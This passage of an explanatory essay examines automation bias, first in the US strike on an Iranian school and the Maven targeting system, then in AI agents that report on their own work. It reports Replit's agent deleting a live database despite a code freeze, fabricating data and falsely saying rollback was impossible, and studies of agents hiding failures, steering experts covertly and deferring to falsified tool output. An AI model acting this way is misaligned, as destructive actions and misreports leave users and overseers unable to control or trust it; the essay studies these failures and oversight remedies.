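Earlier figures were higher. Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, according to The New York Times (2026), while CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited state media reports that at least 168 children and 14 teachers had died. The prosecutor described 168 as the earlier total death toll, so state media may have counted some adults twice.

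### How the record went out of date

The school building was once part of the naval base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it were removed, three public entrances were opened, and a sports field and brightly painted walls were added.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, still labelled the building as a military target. It passed that label to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, whose officers used the agency's data to create the strike coordinates. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings gave this account anonymously to The New York Times in March. At that time, investigators did not know whether the agency had newer information.

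At least one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

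That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times reported that Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA. That may help explain why the entry got so little attention.

The Decoder adds that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence, the entrances and the playground had appeared, and its age alone would not explain the mistake. Either nobody looked closely at the images, or somebody did and left the label unchanged.

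Other sources could have corrected the record. Air Force Times notes that the school had its own website and was active on social media. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

US procedures also call for intelligence officers to verify a target with imagery from another agency when the DIA's data is old. Albergotti's sources said people would have reviewed the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and would have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images if they had noticed anything odd. But reviewers with outdated information had little reason to ask for a comparison, and without one they were unlikely to learn that their information was outdated.

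A further, optional step called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command carried out the vetting.

A similar mistake happened in 1999, long before the current generation of AI. The CIA, relying partly on outdated maps, wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens.

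### What the Maven Smart System does

American planners used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform that the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the platform combines many kinds of data on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and documents. Image-recognition software marks possible targets in video with a yellow box. A user can select a target, compare the available weapons, and order the strike. Before Maven, staff used eight or nine separate systems to do this.

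A map with 179 sources can look well corroborated even though not all of them bear on every question. Radar, for example, may show where a building is without showing who uses it. If the label "military" came only from the DIA's entry, then the target list, the coordinates and any map that displayed the label all depended on that entry. The Pentagon has not published what Maven displayed for the school, or whether planners could see the age of the record.

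Maven also made planning much faster. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has said that one person can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Assuming eight-hour days and a five-day week, that is a drop from four hours of work per strike to about 14 seconds.

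Other people could have checked the intelligence carefully before those 14 seconds. But staff have almost no chance to notice a playground in 14 seconds, whereas they had many when they spent four hours on a target. Anyone who had relied on planners to catch mistakes needed another way to catch them.

A longer target list can also lead to more mistaken strikes, even if reviewers are as careful as ever. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. If 1% of the records are out of date, a list of 100 targets contains one bad record and a list of 1,000 contains ten. To keep the number of mistaken strikes the same, reviewers would have to cut the share of bad records they miss to a tenth.

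Human Rights Watch (2026) says US forces had improved their targeting in recent years, partly by using teams that advised on the civilian surroundings of a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then had most of these teams dismantled. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

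### A warning that staff expected from Maven

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September 2026, cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review who said overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Maven had helped cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

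Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This doesn't contradict the officials, because Maven may have worked as designed while some of its users believed it ran a check that nobody had built.

If that is what happened, the staff made an omission error by treating the absence of a warning as clearance. The absence of a warning is evidence that a record is current only if the software checks for outdated records. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated records. Software that catches 80% of them, with no false alarms, leaves four among the 984 targets it doesn't flag, or 0.4%. Software that doesn't check leaves all 20, or 2%. An unflagged target looks the same in both cases, so for a planner who wrongly believes that the check exists, the actual risk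 is about five times what they assume.

A display could prevent this misunderstanding by showing when someone last verified each target and by what means. A label such as "Last confirmed 2012" would be hard to mistake for clearance. Training could also cover the checks the software does not make.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats the change as a fix for the gap the investigators described. The new function suggests that such a check was feasible, but it doesn't prove that Palantir had a duty to provide one earlier, and manufacturers often improve a product after an accident they did not cause.

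The new function could also give planners more reason to skip their own checks. It is a cross-check only if it uses a source other than the old database entry, such as a recent image or a public map. Someone also needs to measure how often it misses a bad record, or planners will again have to guess what an unmarked target means.

### Warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

Two months before Bloomberg's report, CNN had described a different failure. It reported that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and had approved strikes, including the one that hit the school.

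The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays more of CNN's account. The alerts, part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, repeatedly prompted users to re-verify the old intelligence. CNN's sources said commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Analysts could not update all the information in time.

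In this account the software gave the right warning, and trusting it more would have helped. The decision to disregard the alert was therefore not automation bias. It also differed from the Therac-25 case, where operators dismissed frequent warnings because they had learned that pauses were harmless. CNN's sources described haste, and a commander in a hurry may disregard a warning while knowing that it could be true.

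The wording of the alerts would help to show how reckless the decision was. According to Common Dreams, officials received alerts that the intelligence behind the target list was years old. Old records were not unusual, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old. If most of the Iranian list carried the same alert, it gave commanders a reason to slow down but did not help them pick out the school. The "Verify" prompt in Skitka's experiment had a similar weakness, because it appeared with every instruction. An alert for this particular building that included the analyst's 2019 note would have been much harder to ignore.

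More warnings would do little about commanders who override them. A stronger safeguard would keep a target off the strike list until an officer had confirmed it with a recent image or signed a statement accepting the risk. This would work somewhat like the interlocks that Atomic Energy of Canada left out of the Therac-25, though a commander could still override it.

The main objection to such checks, that war leaves no time for them, is stronger for a Patriot crew with one minute to decide than for a building on a list drawn up in advance. If comparing a recent image with the record takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours of work, or ten hours for 50 analysts. The New York Times reports that the DIA and its satellite-imagery counterpart have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts working with the military's regional and other commands. Some would have had other urgent work,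 and the full list contained more targets than were struck on the first day. Still, a commander without enough analysts could have postponed strikes on the targets with the oldest records. The delay would have meant losing surprise at those sites, but surprise matters less for a building than for a missile launcher, which can be moved.

### Can both accounts be true?

Bloomberg's sources said a warning never appeared, while CNN's said commanders bypassed warnings. Both accounts could be true, because they may concern different software and different people. Commanders could have received a general alert about the database while the staff who finalised targets in Maven saw nothing unusual about the school.

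In that case, it is also unclear whether the database's warnings carried over into Maven. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read the mark. If Maven imported a target's label and coordinates without the alert that they were old, the planners faced a similar problem. No official has publicly said that this happened. A log of which users saw which alerts, and when, could show whether it did.

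The sources' motives are another reason for caution. Staff who approved a bad target have an interest in saying they expected the software to catch the error. Analysts who maintained the old records would look better if commanders had ignored their warnings. Palantir has a product to sell. Both reports rely on anonymous officials, so outsiders cannot tell how far these interests shaped the officials' accounts.

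### Were people or AI to blame?

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite images and build target lists. They said the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance, probably from a list compiled over decades. AI mostly helps the military with unknown or moving targets. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

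They make a convincing case about where the error began. A person had to change the building's label and nobody did, and the Belgrade bombing shows that the same mistake can happen without Maven. But why nobody caught the error is a separate question. Albergotti's article appeared before CNN reported the bypassed warnings and before Bloomberg reported what staff had expected of Maven, but it already quoted Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, on the risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

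Albergotti also argues that AI probably would not have made this error, since a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. This is plausible, but only if someone had set up such a search and someone else had acted on the result. An analyst found the school without AI in 2019, but this made no difference because the finding stayed in the wrong system.

Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI, goes too far in the other direction. The officials he describes listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, and overreliance is something people do. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes a more useful diagnosis from Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, who said that civilian casualties had often resulted from unchallenged false assumptions, and that if AI simply copies existing military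 tasks, "it can speed up that type of error".

### Claude's role

Much of the early speculation concerned Claude, Anthropic's language model. According to CSIS, Claude powered Maven's language features at the time of the war. Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times reports that it helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) reports that Maven also contained prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's technology.

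Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official and co-author of *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared the military's use of Claude to using a chatbot in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. She said Claude had no connection to systems that could launch a weapon.

The Decoder, by contrast, writes that Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one". This is hard to reconcile with The New York Times's account, unless "suggested" means that Claude helped to sort or rank targets already on a list. Neither account shows that Claude processed the school's record. If the building was on a list compiled over decades, nobody needed a language model to propose it, but a model could still have summarised the old intelligence for a planner. The public evidence doesn't show whether that happened.

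The Pentagon has since stopped using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over safeguards for military AI. Sankar said in October that other companies' models had replaced it. Changing the model would not correct an old entry in the target database.

### The findings the Pentagon has not released

The Pentagon had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, an official told the Associated Press (2026). President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. In July, members of Congress called for the Pentagon to release its findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November 2026, almost nine months after the strike, according to O'Connor.

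Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 15 October that the investigation had been nearly finished for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff that the Pentagon's report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) noted that the administration had still not admitted carrying out the attack.

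A United Nations fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion than the one leaked from the Pentagon. In September, Crust News reports, the mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a US war crime. In its view, the building was easy to recognise as a school, and leaving the targeting database out of date was worse than "mere negligence". The State Department dismissed these findings as not credible.

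Publication might not settle which warnings appeared and who saw them. CNN reported in July that nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review of the strike and that the DIA had been asked to take part only in an initial, more superficial one. An official told CNN that "there was no detailed analysis conducted" and that Central Command had blocked others from looking into the strike. Central Command's own investigation is separate and may be more thorough, but the command also created the coordinates, and its officers were responsible for checking the data behind them.

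## AI agents that report on their own work

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or using other software. It also reports what it did, and its user relies on that report to decide what to do next. A doctor who doubts an AI's reading of a scan can look at the scan, but an agent's user may have only the report unless they inspect the files, databases and logs themselves.

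The Therac-25's program also controlled a machine and reported on it, but it could display only messages that its programmer had written in advance. An agent composes new text each time, so it can produce a fluent explanation of something that never happened. The same model also produces both the agent's actions and its account of them. If the model has wrongly treated a test as passed, it will carry on with the task and report that the test passed. Asking the agent whether it is sure only consults the same model again. A log of every command, kept by separate software, is a cross-check because it does not depend on the agent's account.

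*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures by giving unsupported results, substituting other sources for unavailable ones, or fabricating files. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action.

### Replit: a recovery that the agent called impossible

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app on Replit, a browser-based programming platform. He had spent nine days instructing Replit's AI agent, which wrote the code. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database of business executives' contacts, although Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning that it should change nothing. Lemkin said that the agent then fabricated reports and user data.

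The agent also gave Lemkin wrong information about recovering his data. Replit has a rollback function that returns an app to an earlier saved state. According to Lemkin's posts of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent told him that rollback did not work for databases and that it had destroyed every version. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin ran the rollback against the agent's advice and got his data back.

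Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim about rollback against Replit's documentation. The Stack points out that the quick-start guide said rollback covered "any database changes", and that Lemkin seemed to believe the agent. The guide also said rollback affected the "development environment", so a careful reader might still have wondered whether it covered live data. The surest check was to try a rollback. Rollback discards any work done since the saved state, including the conversation with the agent, but there should be little recent work to lose during a freeze, and a user can copy the conversation first. If an attempt costs £100 and rebuilding the data would cost £10,000, the attempt is worthwhile when the chance of success is more than 1%.

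Lemkin had a strong reason to test the claim because he knew his data was gone. Fabricated reports and user data are more dangerous in this respect, because they look like normal output and nothing prompts the user to test them.

The agent later wrote what looked like a confession, saying that it had "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission", according to Tom's Hardware. An operator could confirm from a log that it ran the commands without permission. Its statement that it panicked is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because the same model had just been wrong about the rollback, and because such models learn from human writing, in which "I panicked" is a common explanation. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* repeated the false claim about recovery, stating as fact that Lemkin could not roll back the changes,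 although the same article reported that Replit had backups.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund. Fortune (2025) lists the changes that Replit announced:

- automatic separation of the development database from the live one;
- improvements to rollback;
- a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but cannot touch the code.

These measures limit the damage an agent can do when it ignores an instruction and make that damage easier to undo, but they don't make its reports more accurate. The freeze had been a request in ordinary language, which the agent could disregard. A separate database works more like the Therac-20's protective circuits, because it protects live data regardless of what the agent does or what the user believes.

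### Experts who adopted the agent's choices

Lemkin could test the agent's claim by seeing whether the database could be restored, but many of an agent's choices have no such test. Anthropic's post *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind the post.

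In one study, 50 people who practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had, analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cooperative subsidised an advice service for its members, and participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to expand or discontinue it. The analysis required four decisions that had no single right answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options.

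| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |

For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analysts, to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

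The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. When the agent argued against a side they had already taken, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. When the researchers later asked for reasons, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

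A coin flip also set which final recommendation the agent favoured, but its direct effect was not statistically significant and was smaller than the agent's influence through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

Both options were defensible, so an analyst who accepted a good argument for one of them did nothing wrong, and the 86% is not an error rate. Analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have been aware of its influence, since people seldom cite the textbook from which they learned an argument. A human colleague who spoke first might have had a similar effect. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study, compares the effect to anchoring and reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated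 its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

KIberblick also lists the study's limits. The study used one task with synthetic data, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though an effect this large is unlikely to come from a flexible analysis.

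The agent may have improved the analyses. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

Any harm comes from what other people infer from an expert's signature. A manager who receives the same conclusion from two analysts will usually count it as two opinions. Suppose both analysts used agents with the same preferences, and each agent followed those preferences 86% of the time, independently for each decision. They would make the same choice on all four decisions 33% of the time, compared with 6% if they chose at random. Real agents have such preferences. KIberblick reports that, when the agent was not assigned a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

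A reviewer looking only for mistakes would not notice an agent's influence, because no individual choice is a mistake. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own.

### When the advice is wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Disputing an agent's report that all is well also takes extra effort, perhaps an afternoon, while accepting it takes one click.

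An AI assistant does not necessarily make checking easier. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people judged an AI's answers on facts, bias and unsafe actions. People were right 62.5% of the time on their own, and 61.7% or 64.5% of the time with help, depending on which of two AI assistants they used. When the AI was wrong, however, they caught 36.7% of the errors alone and 20.6% with help. They did better with help when the AI was right, so an organisation that tracks only its reviewers' overall accuracy would see little change.

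Users' opinions of an AI are also a poor warning that it is misleading them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports an experiment with 233 people who made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some consulted an AI adviser with a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. In the financial scenarios, this raised the preference for worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 87% of participants called one version of the misleading adviser helpful, and 79% said the same of the other version, which used known influence tactics. For a neutral adviser, the figure was 97.5%.

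Expertise offers some protection against an agent's mistakes. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals took a real company's data-science hiring test using the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they completed less of the test, so an employer who counted only finished tasks would have favored the people who checked less.

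### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make Bainbridge's irony worse. In their account, the user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging its results and foreseeing side effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and messages faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users get "approval fatigue" and start approving without reading. Their own skills also fade from lack of practice.

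Training could also create a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions, and a tired user may approve a summary because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If training treats that approval as a sign of good work, the next version may produce more confident, simplified summaries, which are harder to scrutinise.

The part of this argument about overload is well supported. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses a study of Anthropic's own staff, which found that agents spent more time waiting for people than working. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker, and the feedback loop is a prediction. The evidence on skill includes research on older automation, developers' own accounts, and an early finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is very different from supervising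 an agent.

Mitchell and colleagues divide their remedies between the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them. They include the following:

- Users record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent stops before a consequential step until the user has explicitly verified it.
- The agent completes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together, instead of asking for many small approvals.
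- Employers plant known errors in the agent's output, and give people who miss them a break or more training.
- Auditors compare the agent's summaries with the raw log of its actions.
- Staff regularly do the underlying task without AI, and nobody approves work that they benefit from.

The evidence for these measures varies. Recording a judgement first did not help in the heart-sound trial, but results from the life-support simulator give some support for planting errors. Comparing summaries with logs would expose a fabricated report directly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how people review an agent's work is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data in performance reviews.

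One could object that better tools would solve this problem without any need to redesign people's jobs. Replit's response supports this, since a separate database works without anyone having to stay vigilant. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that explanations and detailed logs help only people who still have the attention and knowledge to use them, and that an explanation can itself be wrong or anchor the user's judgment. Their reply is convincing for tools that give the user more to read, but less so for tools that restrict what an agent can do. Two of their own proposals, limits on the agent's autonomy and a mandatory stop before risky steps, are partly restrictions of this kind. Such restrictions work only where someone can specify the danger in advance, such as deleting a live database, so they don't help an operator judge whether yield per hectare is the right thing to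 measure.

### AI models misled by other software

An AI model can also be the operator, because agents act on the output of other programs. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied models that audit code for security flaws with the help of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They used pairs of functions, one flawed because it lacked a safety check and the other with the check added by a programmer. The model received the code along with notes from the analyser, some of which Liu and Gao had falsified to report the missing check as present (a false assurance) or the added check as missing (a false alarm).

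Across 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it. When told that a check was missing, the models looked for it and found it, but they seldom looked when told that a check was present. False assurances are more dangerous because they can leave a flaw in the code, while false alarms mainly waste time.

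Instructions to treat the notes sceptically did not reliably help. The best one raised accuracy by 18 points in the first set of functions but not in a new set. Liu and Gao got better results by having the model compare each note with the code in a separate request, then showing the auditing model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances, and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant. The study covered only C and C++ functions, shown to the models in isolation.

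*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports a small pilot with 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Four of Anthropic's Claude models first answered from the image alone. They then had access to a false finding, either as the output of an analysis tool they could choose to use or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table shows how often each model abandoned an initially correct answer.

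| Model | Correct at first | Abandoned with the false tool output | Abandoned after the false radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Neither Opus 5 nor Sonnet 5 had well-calibrated trust in the tool. Opus 5 mostly ignored it, which can look like scepticism. In 16 of 18 cases, Opus 5 gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false, even though its unaided answers were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it did not see the false finding in those cases.

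The models deferred far more often to the supposed radiologist than to the tool, but Roy and colleagues warn that the label may not be the reason. The tool's output arrived as structured data that the model had requested, while the radiologist's finding appeared as ordinary text in the conversation. The model may have treated that text like a statement from its user. The percentages are rough because the study covered few cases and only one manufacturer. Gaube and colleagues found no such difference among physicians.

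When a model abandoned a correct answer, its explanation almost never mentioned a conflict, and most explanations cited the image as the basis for the new answer. In one case, Opus 5 first described a normal diaphragm with no sign of over-inflated lungs. After the false finding, it described "hyperexpanded lungs", in agreement with the radiologist. A doctor who read only the second account would see a confident reading of the image and have no reason to suspect that the model had changed its answer. The doctor could discover the change only if other software had saved the first answer.

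These results also matter for plans to have one AI check another. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed its task. The judges abandoned 7% to 14% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model, when someone who admitted to having "only skimmed this quickly" tentatively suggested the opposite. An AI judge may be similarly swayed by an agent's confident summary of its own work. It would be a better cross-check if it worked from the files and logs.

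### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices and systems used for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the article.

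Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the role. It must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, where it controls them, for at least six months. This logging duty could considerably help someone who needs to check an agent's account, as it would have helped the branch managers who could not see Fujitsu's records.

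When the Act passed in 2024, these duties were set to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, the duties would not yet apply to anyone. The Act also exempts military systems, and a general coding agent like Replit's would not normally count as high-risk.

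Making people aware of automation bias is not enough, as Skitka's training experiment and the trial of physicians with flawed ChatGPT advice showed. The clause on automation bias would therefore change very little if a provider could meet it with a paragraph in the manual. But the article requires more than awareness, because an overseer can't effectively interpret or reverse an output without some way to find out that it is wrong. A regulator could therefore ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors, such as their results on planted errors, and for access to records that do not depend on the system's own summary.

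Article 14 prescribes a specific check for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The checks need to be separate because a second officer who looks at the same match score adds little to the first officer's judgement. Both officers need to compare the faces themselves, and the second should not know what the first decided.
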